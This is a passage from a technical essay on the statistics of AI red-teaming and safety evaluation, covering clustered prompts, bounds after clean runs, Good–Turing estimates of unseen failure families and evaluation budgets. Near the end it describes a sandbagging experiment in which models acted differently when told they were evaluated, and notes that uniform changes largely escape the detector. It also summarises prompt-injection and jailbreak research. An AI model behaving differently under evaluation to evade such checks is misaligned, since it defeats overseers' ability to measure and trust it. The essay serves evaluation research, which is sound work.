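where $n_c$ is the number of prompts in cluster $c$. This changes the correction that Jin and colleagues made when they counted their 200 queries as 162. Their ten groups of near-duplicates hold 12, 9, 7, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 queries, which makes $m$ 2.43 for the whole set. If a model treated every group alike, the plain average over all 200 queries would be only as precise as one from 82 independent queries. The error margin would be too narrow by a factor of 1.56, not 1.11. Their smaller correction would be right for the plain average only if $\rho$ were about 0.16.

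### When nothing fails

If a model fails no prompts, the standard error formula gives zero, which would mean perfect certainty. Testers instead calculate an upper bound, the highest failure rate at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 520 independent prompts produces a failure, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 prompts. With the effective sample size of 274, the bound rises to 1.09%.

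Kaur warns that this substitution is only a heuristic. The design effect corrects a variance, whereas the bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures at all, and its formula requires a whole number of independent trials. A better method is the *beta-binomial model*, which gives each cluster its own failure rate, drawn from a flexible curve called a beta distribution. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) sets out the mathematics. For an average failure rate $p$, the curve has the parameters

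$$\alpha=\frac{p(1-\rho)}{\rho},\qquad \beta=\frac{(1-p)(1-\rho)}{\rho}$$

and the chance that a model passes all $m$ prompts in a cluster is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{m}\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+k-1}\right)$$

Each factor is the chance that the model passes the next prompt after passing all the earlier ones. When $\rho$ is 0.1, the first prompt in a cluster has a failure chance of $p$, the second $0.9p$ and the tenth $0.5p$, because each pass makes it more likely that the model handles the whole cluster safely. Passing all ten prompts is about as much evidence against failures as passing 7.0 independent ones. The 52 clusters are therefore equivalent to about 364 independent prompts, and the upper bound is 0.82%.

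| Correlation within clusters | Effective sample size | Bound using effective size | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 274 | 1.09% | 0.82% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 52 | 5.6% | 5.6% |

The heuristic is too cautious in the middle rows, though the beta-binomial bound also assumes that failure rates across clusters follow a beta distribution. If all the risk lay in a minority of clusters with equal failure rates, the bound at a correlation of 0.1 would be 0.89% instead of 0.82%.

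A bigger difficulty is that a run with no failures gives no information about $\rho$, since every cluster has the same result. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a security experiment in which the event of interest never occurred in 141 observations from nine configurations. Treating the observations as independent would have put the upper limit at about 2.7%, but the researchers counted each configuration once and reported 29.9%. A red-teamer could estimate $\rho$ from similar models that did fail some prompts. Without such data, the safe choice is to count each cluster as one observation, which in the example raises the bound to 5.6%.

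### Calculating the error from the results

When a model does fail some prompts, the tester can calculate the error without assuming equal clusters or choosing a value for $\rho$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended *cluster-robust standard errors*, a standard tool in the social sciences. Apart from a small adjustment for sample size, the formula is

$$SE=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(x_i-\bar x)\Big)^2}$$

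where $x_i$ is the result on prompt $i$ and $\bar x$ is the average. The calculation adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. Deviations in the same direction reinforce one another, and opposite ones cancel.

With ten prompts in five pairs and two failures, the usual formula gives a standard error of 12.6 percentage points regardless of which prompts fail. The cluster-robust formula gives 17.9 points if both failures are in the same pair and 11.0 if they are in different pairs.

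Miller measured the effect on three ability tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the usual one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10. MGSM is the closest to a collection of reworded requests, because it asks each of 250 maths questions in ten languages. Its ratio was 1.88, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 within questions and an effective sample size of about 700 instead of 2,500.

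*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that the method can give standard errors that are too small when there are fewer than roughly 20 clusters, and recommends corrected versions for such cases. The formula also gives a standard error of zero when a run has no failures, so it can't replace the upper bound there. Otherwise there is little reason to leave out the correction for clustering, since free software such as *evalci* (2026) calculates it from a table of results.

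### A fixed list or a wider population

Whether duplicates call for a correction depends on the claim being made. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the exact questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on the larger population of similar questions.

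For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the model's responses, and a duplicate is just another question on the list. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that the usual error bar is too wide for this purpose. For generalized accuracy, the choice of questions adds uncertainty, and near-duplicates mean that the test has sampled fewer distinct questions than it lists. The statement that a model "rarely helps with harmful requests" is a claim about generalized accuracy, so its error bar needs to account for near-duplicates.

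Keller and colleagues recommend *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate how much of the variation lies between questions and how much between repeated responses to the same question. In their analysis of 22 language models on three ability tests, these models often gave narrower error bars than simple averages, at the price of more assumptions. A red-teamer could add a term for each cluster of near-duplicates:

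$$\log\frac{P(\text{failure})}{1-P(\text{failure})}=\mu+u_{c}+v_{j}$$

Here $\mu$ sets the overall failure rate, $u_c$ is the extra risk shared by cluster $c$, and $v_j$ is the extra risk of prompt $j$. A wide spread in $u_c$ corresponds to a high $\rho$. The testlet model from item response theory handles dependence similarly.

The tester also has to decide what counts as a cluster, and that choice can change the conclusion. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested whether the knowledge test MMLU-Pro has enough questions to separate neighbouring models in its top ten. Treating the questions as independent left four of the nine pairs unresolved. Clustering by subtopic left five unresolved, and clustering by four difficulty levels left all nine unresolved. The median correlation within difficulty levels was only 0.019, but with about 3,000 questions per level, this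 produces a design effect of 58.

Such a large correction is hard to justify, because nobody builds a test by drawing difficulty levels at random. A cluster should be a group of prompts that another tester might have included or left out as a whole, such as a request and its rewordings. Risk categories that a collection covers by design are not a random sample either, so differences between them don't need to widen the error bar.

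### What a clean run can show

Even with fully independent prompts, a clean run is weak evidence about rare failures. Kaur calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 will pass 520 independent prompts without a failure 59.4% of the time:

$$(1-0.001)^{520}=0.594$$

A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59.4% chance of passing 520 independent prompts without a failure. If the prompts formed clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, that chance would rise to 69.5% under a beta-binomial model. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would pass 520 independent prompts only 0.5% of the time. To keep the chance of a false all-clear below 5%, a test needs 299 independent prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 at 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 at 1 in 10,000.

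Kaur also asks how far a clean run should change someone's mind. Suppose the harm rate is either $p$ or half of $p$. The *likelihood ratio* compares how probable a clean run is in the two cases:

$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

With 520 prompts and $p$ at 1 in 100, the ratio is 0.07, so a clean run multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. With $p$ at 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77 and a clean run multiplies the odds by only 1.3. The shift needed depends on the stakes. For a regulator who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, Kaur's rule requires a factor of 100. Reaching that factor takes a clean run of 915 prompts when $p$ is 1 in 100, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000.

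Kaur uses these results to defend benchmarks against the charge that they are nearly worthless, and the defence succeeds for common failures. However, one supporting comparison is less impressive than it sounds. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, Kaur finds that a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. But that rate predicts about five failures in 520 prompts, so a single failure favours the lower rate, just as a clean run does. At harm rates below about 1 in 750, one failure carries more evidence than a clean run and counts against the model.

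### Why paraphrases don't fix the problem

If 520 prompts are too few, a tester might have a language model paraphrase each request many times. This increases the number of prompts cheaply, but the number of distinct requests stays the same. With $C$ requests and $m$ versions of each, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{Cm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

which can never exceed $C/\rho$. For 52 requests and a correlation of 0.1, the limit is 520. Ten versions of each request give an effective size of 274, and thirty versions give 400.

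Paraphrases are also a very inefficient way to rule out rare failures. If the harm rate is 1 in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 unrelated prompts to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. Under the beta-binomial model, a tester who paraphrases 52 requests would need about 5,100 versions of each, or about 266,000 prompts in total, to do the same.

The calculation assumes that the paraphrases are ordinary variations on the same requests. Rewording can also expose a weakness that the original prompts missed, as it did with AdvBench, but it then tests a different kind of request and doesn't make the estimate of the original failure rate more precise.

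### Prompts, responses and campaigns

A bound of "3 divided by $n$" means nothing until the tester has stated what $n$ counts. Running 100 prompts ten times each produces 1,000 responses, but the ten responses to a prompt form a cluster. Miller separates the variance of the average into two parts:

$$\text{variance}=\frac{V_{\text{between}}+V_{\text{within}}/K}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts, $K$ is the number of responses to each, and the two terms are the variation between prompts and between responses to the same prompt. More responses shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, a second response per question cuts the variance by a third, but no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds.

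Repeated responses still help to show how a model handles a particular prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single responses from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict over 20 responses. The two agreed 92.5% of the time, so a test with one response per prompt would misclassify about one prompt in 13.

The success rate per prompt can also change while the rate per response stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses from Llama 2 models to each of 100 harmful prompts. Making the responses more random left the success rate per response at about 20%, except at the most random settings. But the share of prompts with at least one success rose, because the successes were spread over more prompts.

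Kaur gives a published example of the confusion this can cause. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones among the 1,640. If a prompt counted as harmful when at least one of its five responses was harmful, the rate per response could be from 0.24% to 1.2%.

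When a human or automated attacker adapts to a model's replies, the whole campaign is one trial, even if it contains 100 probes. A second independent trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Suppose five such campaigns of 100 probes all fail. Treating the 500 probes as independent would give an upper bound of 0.6% on the success rate per probe. The correct count is five trials, which gives an upper bound of 45% on the chance that the next campaign succeeds.

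A failed campaign can still be much stronger evidence of safety than a clean prompt. In another of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds of safety by nine, as much as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts when the harm rate is 1 in 1,000. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptably safe models, the factor drops to 1.5. To judge how reassuring a failed attack is, the tester therefore needs to know how often it works on models known to be unsafe and on models known to be acceptably safe, not just that its overall success rate is high. Laboratories rarely report either rate.

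### Precise estimates of the wrong average

Wider error bars account for the lost precision, but they don't remove the hidden extra weight given to requests that appear more often than others.

Ten prompts might represent five requests, with one request, about fraud, appearing in six versions and the other four appearing once each. A tester can weight every prompt equally, or weight every request equally and divide each request's weight among its versions.

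| | One weight per prompt | One weight per request |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate if the model fails only the fraud request | 60% | 20% |
| Failure rate if it fails only one of the others | 10% | 20% |
| Effective sample size if versions always agree | 2.5 | 5 |
| Effective sample size if versions are unrelated | 10 | 6 |

The model fails one request in five in both cases, but weighting by prompt gives 60% in one and 10% in the other. In general, the gap between the two averages is

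$$\frac{\text{Cov}(n_c,y_c)}{\bar n}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of versions of request $c$, $y_c$ is the model's failure rate on them, and $\bar n$ is the average number of versions. The gap is zero if the model's failures have nothing to do with how often a request appears. Collecting more prompts in the same lopsided way would make the wrong answer more precise.

In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) compared the two weightings on four sets of security-testing prompts and two small models, Mamba and Pythia. They grouped prompts by the similarity of their embeddings and gave each group equal weight. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

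On one set, the attack success rate per prompt was 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. Weighting by embedding cluster narrowed the gap to 26% against 24%, and weighting by human-labelled cluster reversed it, to 20% against 23%. On the other three sets, weighting by embedding cluster moved the averages by no more than about three percentage points. Unequal duplication can change a comparison between models, though it often doesn't, and the result can depend on how the prompts are clustered.

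The usual 95% interval for Mamba on that first set runs from 22% to 40%, while the corrected interval, based on human-labelled clusters, runs from 20% to 20%. Correcting for repeated prompts would normally widen an interval. This one is narrow because the calculation treats the clusters as fixed and has 25 responses to every prompt, so it describes performance on this benchmark and not on similar prompts in general.

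Giving each distinct request equal weight is a sensible default when the duplicates are an accident of how the collection grew. A tester who knows how common each request is in real use should weight by those frequencies. If those frequencies are unknown, reporting both the per-request and per-prompt averages shows how much the result depends on the duplicates.

### Discounting similar attacks

The same reasoning applies to collections of attack methods. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimate what it would cost an attacker to find a *universal jailbreak*, which they define as one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. Their organisation, FAR.AI, tested 1,500 attack candidates assembled from 67 building blocks. Ten successful candidates might be ten separate weaknesses or one weakness in ten versions, so the estimate uses an effective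 number of successes:

$$N=\frac{(\sum_v w_v)^2}{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{R}\,\mathbf{w}}$$

The weight $w_v$ is the estimated chance that candidate $v$ would pass FAR.AI's staged screening. Each entry $R_{uv}$ in the table $\mathbf{R}$ is the similarity of candidates $u$ and $v$, from 0 to 1, based on the share of building blocks they have in common (leaving out any that all candidates use). The denominator adds up $w_u w_v R_{uv}$ over all pairs, including each candidate paired with itself.

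With two identical candidates of weight 1, every entry in $\mathbf{R}$ is 1 and $N=2^2/4=1$. With two completely distinct candidates, only the diagonal entries are 1 and $N=2^2/2=2$. All four together give $N=4^2/6=2.67$. This is below 3 because the identical pair has twice the weight of either distinct candidate. Halving the weight of each copy would give $N=3$.

If $\mathbf{R}$ held correlations between results and all the weights were equal, $N$ would be the effective sample size from the start of the section, extended to clusters of any shape. In FAR.AI's version, $\mathbf{R}$ instead measures how similarly the candidates are constructed. Two candidates could share most of their building blocks and still succeed against different models, or share none and exploit the same weakness. $N$ is therefore closer to a measure of overlap in wording than of overlap in responses.

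Timm and colleagues multiply the estimated cost by the effective number of candidates without the similarity discount, divided by $N$. In the four-candidate example, this factor is $4/2.67=1.5$, so the estimated cost rises by half. The cost rises because an attacker searching at random takes longer, on average, to hit one cluster of similar successes than one of several scattered ones.

The correction stops working when every candidate fails, as happened with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because all the weights are zero and the factor becomes zero divided by zero. For these models, the leaderboard uses the same "3 divided by $n$" rule as for a clean benchmark run and reports that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. That rule counts similar failed candidates as separate attempts. If the candidates were equivalent to only half as many independent attempts,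 the lower limit would be about $7,100.

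## What can a prompt contribute besides ranking models?

A prompt that doesn't help rank models can still uncover an unknown failure. Testers looking for such failures gain most from a successful attack that belongs to a new failure family, meaning that it exploits a weakness no earlier success exploited. The attack success rate can be the same whether a thousand successful attacks exploit three weaknesses or hundreds, so these testers would also like to know how likely the next success is to reveal a new family.

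### Counting failures like species

An ecologist who samples insects in a rain forest catches the common species repeatedly and misses many of the rare ones. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies ecologists' methods for this problem to fuzzing, which is testing software with huge numbers of generated inputs. Each input is like a captured insect, and its species is whatever it makes the software do, such as the path it takes through the code or the memory error it causes. The paper's central hypothesis is that the rare species already found are a guide to those still missing. There are probably more species to find if many have turned up only once, and few if even the rarest has turned up ten times.

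In red teaming, each successful attack is an insect and each failure family is a species. The chance that the next success belongs to an unseen family is approximately

$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of successes and $f_1$ is the number of families with exactly one success. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while working on German ciphers in the Second World War.

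Suppose a red team has 1,000 successes in 60 families, and 12 of those families have only one success each. The estimated chance that the next success belongs to a new family is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. This is the chance that a success picked at random from the 1,000 belongs to a family that doesn't appear among the other 999. The next success is in nearly the same position relative to the existing 1,000. At this rate, the team will need about 83 more successes, on average, to find its 61st family.

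Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, gives a formula for the error, which makes the standard error roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{2f_2}{n}+\frac{f_1}{n}\left(1-\frac{f_1}{n}\right)\right]}$$

where $f_2$ is the number of families with exactly two successes. If there are eight of these, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, so the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.3%.

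A related formula, Chao1, estimates the number of missing families as $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, which is nine in this example. Ecologists treat the result as a minimum. If nine families shared 1.2% of the successes, each would account for about one success in 750 on average. Neither number measures severity, so one of the nine could be the most dangerous family.

A tester running a fuzzer can use these estimates before finding any bugs, because every input takes some path through the code and the paths can be counted. A red team whose attacks have all failed has no families to count, so it can only use the upper bound for a run with no successful attacks.

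### Attackers repeat what works

Good–Turing assumes that the successes are independent draws from a source that doesn't change. Red-teamers seldom work that way, because a person or program that finds a working attack usually tries variations on it. If the team in the example makes one working variation of each of its 12 rarest attacks, every family then has at least two members. The estimate drops from 1.2% to zero, although the team has learned nothing about the families it hasn't seen.

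Automated attackers can also produce less varied attacks as they learn. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one language model to attack another and rewarded it only for success. Tava measured variety by sampling eight attacks on each of 26 AdvBench requests and averaging the embedding distances between attacks on the same request. After 24 training updates, that average fell by 37% to 39% in three runs, while the success rate on the first attempt rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. The drop was smaller when Tava compared only attacks of similar length, so changes in length explain part of it. In two of the runs, variety rose at first, by as much as 66%. Pooling successes from different stages of training therefore breaks the assumption behind the estimate, because they come from different sources.

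Böhme had reason to expect similar trouble, because the fuzzer in that study, AFL, chooses new inputs based on the results of earlier ones. Yet over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs, the estimates had fairly low bias, and they improved as inputs accumulated. This is encouraging, but a red team produces far fewer successes than a fuzzer produces inputs, so the errors may still be large after a thousand attacks.

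The method is safer if a red team counts campaigns instead of successes. Böhme also describes a model in which one sample can contain several species, so a red team could treat each independent campaign as one sample and count the families that turned up in exactly one campaign. If 50 campaigns produced 12 such families, the next campaign should find about 12/50, or 0.24, new families. Variations within a campaign then don't affect the estimate, because a family that turns up thirty times in one campaign still counts once.

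Even then, the estimate covers only failures that this kind of attacker can find. An attacker that writes only English prompts can bring its estimate down to zero without revealing anything about failures in other languages. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) describes an algorithm that makes a separate Good–Turing estimate for each source and uses them to choose which source to sample next. A red team with several attack methods could likewise make a separate estimate for each.

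### How finely to divide the failures

The estimate also depends on what counts as one family. It ranges from zero, if all 1,000 successes belong to one family, to 100%, if each success is its own family. Dividing the families more finely can raise the estimate but never lower it, because a family with one member can't be split, and splitting a larger one may create new single-member families.

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, discuss this problem for language-model errors in general. They distinguish the categories researchers choose from the underlying failure modes, which nobody can observe directly, and point out that the categories depend on how finely the researchers decided to divide the errors. One taxonomy they cite, ErrorAtlas, sorts the errors of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories. With categories that broad, a red team would soon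 stop finding new ones, even if it were still finding new weaknesses.

For a developer, the most useful rule is probably to put two attacks in the same family if one repair stops both. This takes a lot of work, because somebody has to make the repair and rerun the attacks. But the estimate then has a practical meaning, because it is the chance that the next successful attack will need a new repair.

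Labelling mistakes matter more than usual because the estimate rests on so few cases. If a labeller wrongly gives 1% of successes families of their own, that adds ten false single-member families to the 12 real ones and nearly doubles the estimate. The judge can also inflate the estimate by marking a safe response unsafe, because that response may not fit any existing family. A red team can catch most of these errors by reading the response in every single-member family, which means 12 responses in the example.

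### Uses so far

No published study appears to have applied Good–Turing to successful attacks on language models. The closest use is in *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026), which classifies security flaws in ordinary software. It accepts a set of categories as complete only if the estimated chance of a new one is below 5% and Chao1 predicts less than one missing category. The red team in the example would meet the first condition, at 1.2%, but fail the second, because Chao1 predicts nine missing families.

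Researchers have used these methods on language models for other purposes. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) uses Chao1 to judge when a sample of benchmark tasks has covered enough domains and skills. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses Good–Turing in a theory of why models make up facts.

Trying the estimate on red-teaming data would take little work, since any team that sorts its successes into families already has the counts. The team could calculate the estimate from the first half of a run and then compare it with the number of new families in the second half.

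### Other measures of variety

Red-teamers usually measure variety in other ways, and these measures describe the attacks already found without estimating what is missing.

*Self-BLEU* measures how many words the prompts in a set have in common. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compares single words and reports one minus the result as a diversity score. Like Jaccard similarity, this measure misses paraphrase, so pairing "Write a poem about a cat" with "Compose some verses about a cat" gives a higher diversity score than pairing it with "Write a poem about a dog."

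Deng and colleagues had an automated attacker write prompts in the voice of an invented character. When it used one fixed expert character, the average success rate across six models rose from 15.3% to 25.7%, while the diversity score fell from 0.592 to 0.580. Deng and colleagues attribute the lower diversity of such prompts to the elements the prompts share with the character. The score can't show whether the attacks exploited fewer weaknesses or merely repeated the character's vocabulary.

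Average embedding distance handles paraphrase better, but Tava's results show that it also reflects subject, style and length. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) instead measures each attack's distance from known attacks. This is better for finding new failures than measuring the spread within a set, though a reworded old attack can still look new.

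He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, avoid comparing texts. They developed a system that attacks AI agents through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, such as an email. They sort the vulnerabilities it finds into categories and calculate two indices:

$$D=1-\sum_k p_k^2,\qquad H=\frac{-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k}{\ln K}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share in category $k$ and $K$ is the number of possible categories. The Gini–Simpson index $D$ is the chance that two randomly chosen finds belong to different categories. The normalised entropy $H$ gives rare categories more weight than $D$ does. The table applies both measures to three imaginary sets of 1,000 successes, with 20 possible families.

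| Distribution of successes | Families found | Gini–Simpson | Entropy | Good–Turing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 in one family, one in each of ten others | 11 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 1.0% |
| 990 in one family, 10 in another | 2 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0% |
| 500 in each of two families | 2 | 0.500 | 0.231 | 0% |

Both indices rate the evenly split set as by far the most varied, although it contains only two families. They measure how evenly the finds are spread, which makes them good for detecting that an attacker is stuck on one approach. But the set with 11 families is much more useful to someone looking for unknown failures. Average embedding distance has the same limitation, because it is proportional to the Gini–Simpson index if attacks within a family are identical and all families are equally far apart.

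A simpler option is to count the categories in which at least one attack has worked, but this count can reach its maximum very early. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) generated attacks on AI agents across nine kinds of harm and 12 strategies. The first 500 successful attacks covered all nine harms and all 12 strategies. They did not yet cover all 108 pairings of harm and strategy, reaching more than 95 in one type of test and more than 65 in the other. The system steered towards neglected combinations, so an unguided attacker would probably take longer to reach the same coverage.

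Finer categories reduce the problem but don't solve it. A category still counts as covered after one success, no matter how many weaknesses it contains. Researchers also can't list in advance a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

### Higher success with less variety

An attacker with a higher success rate can find fewer distinct failures. He et al. ran their system with only the part that follows up promising attacks, and then with only the part that looks for new ones. Following up promising attacks gave a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while looking for new ones gave a success rate of 40.0% and found 81. They count each combination of consequence, method and place of injection as one vulnerability, so some of the 81 may share an underlying weakness.

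Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, found the same pattern with up to 529 attempts per scenario. Reworking a known attack succeeded in 67.0% of scenarios but used only 20 of the 34 techniques in their taxonomy, while working through the taxonomy systematically succeeded in 42.9% and used 31. The technique count favours the systematic search because that search followed the same taxonomy used for counting. Damianakis and Psounis reduced this advantage by labelling each success from its text alone, ignoring the technique the attacker had intended.

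A tester who chose between these searches by success rate would pick the narrower one in both studies. But a high success rate and breadth don't always conflict. When He and colleagues used both parts of their system together, the success rate rose to 52.4% and the number of distinct vulnerabilities rose to 96.

*ProbeLLM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.86 between a model's error rate and the number of failure clusters found in it. This seems to conflict with the other results, but it compares different models under one search method, whereas they compare search methods on the same target. When a model fails more often, the search also has more failures to sort, which by itself tends to produce more clusters.

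### Prompts that every model passes

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped 188 of their 5,255 items because these had no answers or received the same verdict for every model. The remaining 5,067 are enough for ranking, but which items look useless depends on the models tested. All 520 AdvBench prompts were kept, so each received an unsafe verdict for at least one model. If only the safest models had been tested, they might all have passed most of these prompts, which the same rule would then have removed.

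A prompt that every model passes can be worth keeping because a later model may fail it. If 192 models pass a prompt and the next version of one of them fails it, something probably went wrong in training. An ability score from item response theory wouldn't reflect the failure, because responses that are all passes give no usable estimate of the prompt's difficulty or discrimination.

Methods that maximise expected information avoid prompts that models rarely fail, because a response with a 1% chance of failure has an uncertainty of only 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even chance. Like the weights in item response theory, this calculation does not account for how severe a failure would be. A 1% chance of catching a model that helps with a nerve agent may be worth more than learning which of two models refuses more phishing requests.

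A model can also pass a prompt by luck, so the prompts it has always passed are not all equally safe. A model that gives an unsafe response to a prompt 5% of the time will pass five tries in a row 77% of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) examines AIR-Bench prompts that drew no unsafe response in five tries. Some drew one when the researchers sampled more responses, and the researchers used the prompts' text and embeddings to predict which ones would. The 10% of prompts that looked most likely to fail contained 25% of these hidden failures for a Qwen model and 19% for a Gemma model, compared with about 10% for a random selection of the same size.

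Some failures are too rare to find by repetition. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports harmful responses that are rare for a supposedly safe model but would still occur at the scale of real use. To estimate such rates, the researchers build a deliberately unsafe version of the model and sample its responses. They then weight each harmful response by how much less likely the original model is to give it:

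$$P(\text{harm})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{harm}}(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

Here $q$ is the unsafe version's distribution of responses and $p$ is the original's. If the unsafe version gives harmful responses half the time, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to give each of those responses, the original's harm rate is one in 200,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so most outside testers can't use it on closed models.

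The same rule also removes prompts that every model fails. A collection meant for finding failures should keep these too, unless the failures come from a faulty scoring rule. A tester can leave both kinds of prompt out of a short ranking test and run them as a separate check.

### Response patterns that don't fit

Very easy and very hard prompts can also help to show that a model is behaving differently on part of a test. If a model fails easy prompts and passes hard ones, the pattern is improbable even when the total score looks normal. Examiners use such patterns to look for cheating or carelessness. The statistic that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use, $l_z$, compares the log-probability of a model's responses with the value expected at its estimated ability $\theta$:

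$$l_z=\frac{\ell-E(\ell)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(\ell)}},\qquad \ell=\sum_j\log P(x_j\mid\theta)$$

Suppose a test has four equally discriminating prompts, two easy and two hard. A model of a given ability has a 90% chance of passing each easy prompt and a 10% chance of passing each hard one. If it passes both easy prompts and fails both hard ones, its $l_z$ is 0.67. If it does the reverse, its score is still two out of four, but its $l_z$ is −6.0.

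If a model had an even chance on all four prompts, every pattern would be equally likely and the statistic would be undefined. An adaptive test is designed to select prompts like these, which makes it efficient for ranking models but poor at detecting unusual patterns.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried the check on 196 HarmBench prompts. They told the models, in standing instructions, that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The researchers call this *sandbagging*, which usually means deliberately doing badly on a test, though here the models looked safer than they were. The instructions applied to every prompt in some runs, and in others only to the model's weakest category of harm or only to prompts containing a trigger phrase.

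The check used a threshold set to flag 10% of 171 ordinary models. It caught 80% to 100% of the runs in which the instruction covered only some prompts, depending on the instruction's wording and which prompts it covered. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the instruction covered all prompts, because a model that is more cautious throughout looks like an ordinary model that happens to be safer. Comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of those runs, but this works only if an auditor tested the model before its behaviour changed.

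A false-positive rate of 10% is high if real cases are rare. Suppose one model in 100 behaves this way and the check catches 90% of them. Among 1,000 models, it would flag nine of the ten real cases and 99 of the others, so about one flag in 12 would be correct. A flag would justify examining a model more closely, but not concluding that it behaves this way. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also acknowledge that models following an instruction may be easier to catch than models trained to deceive.

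The experiment doesn't directly support keeping prompts that every model passes, since the researchers had already removed them. A model that pretends to be safer would pass those prompts anyway. The evidence of pretense comes from passing prompts that models of its apparent ability nearly always fail. Passing a prompt that it had a 5% chance of passing lowers $\ell$ by 3.0, while a 99.9% chance lowers it by only 0.001.

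Prompts that models always pass would help more in the opposite case, when a model feigns weakness or training has damaged its safeguards, because a single failure on a prompt with a 99.9% chance of success lowers $\ell$ by 6.9. To include these prompts, an auditor would first have to assume a difficulty for them.

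## How should a limited evaluation budget be divided?

A tester can use a fixed budget for more prompts, more responses to each prompt, more careful judging, or preparatory work such as calibration. The best mix depends on whether the goal is to rank models, estimate a failure rate or find new failures.

### What an evaluation pays for

Short responses from chat models cost very little. Spagliardi and colleagues ran 29 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks and collected about 370,000 responses for about $100, or 0.03 cents each. Agents cost far more because one attempt can take dozens of steps, each requiring at least one model call (*EarlyEval*, 2026). The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts (*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, 2026). That is $1.84 per attempt, nearly 7,000 times the cost of a multiple-choice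 answer.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that testing one agent on eight of HAL's benchmarks costs a median of about $800 in fees to model providers. A single pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, costs several hundred dollars. The most expensive of the three models in *EarlyEval* cost more than $2,200 to test on a related benchmark that includes images. These benchmarks test ability, but safety tests of agents involve the same kind of long attempts, so they should cost similar amounts. Running every HAL attempt eight times to see how reliable the agents are would raise HAL's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

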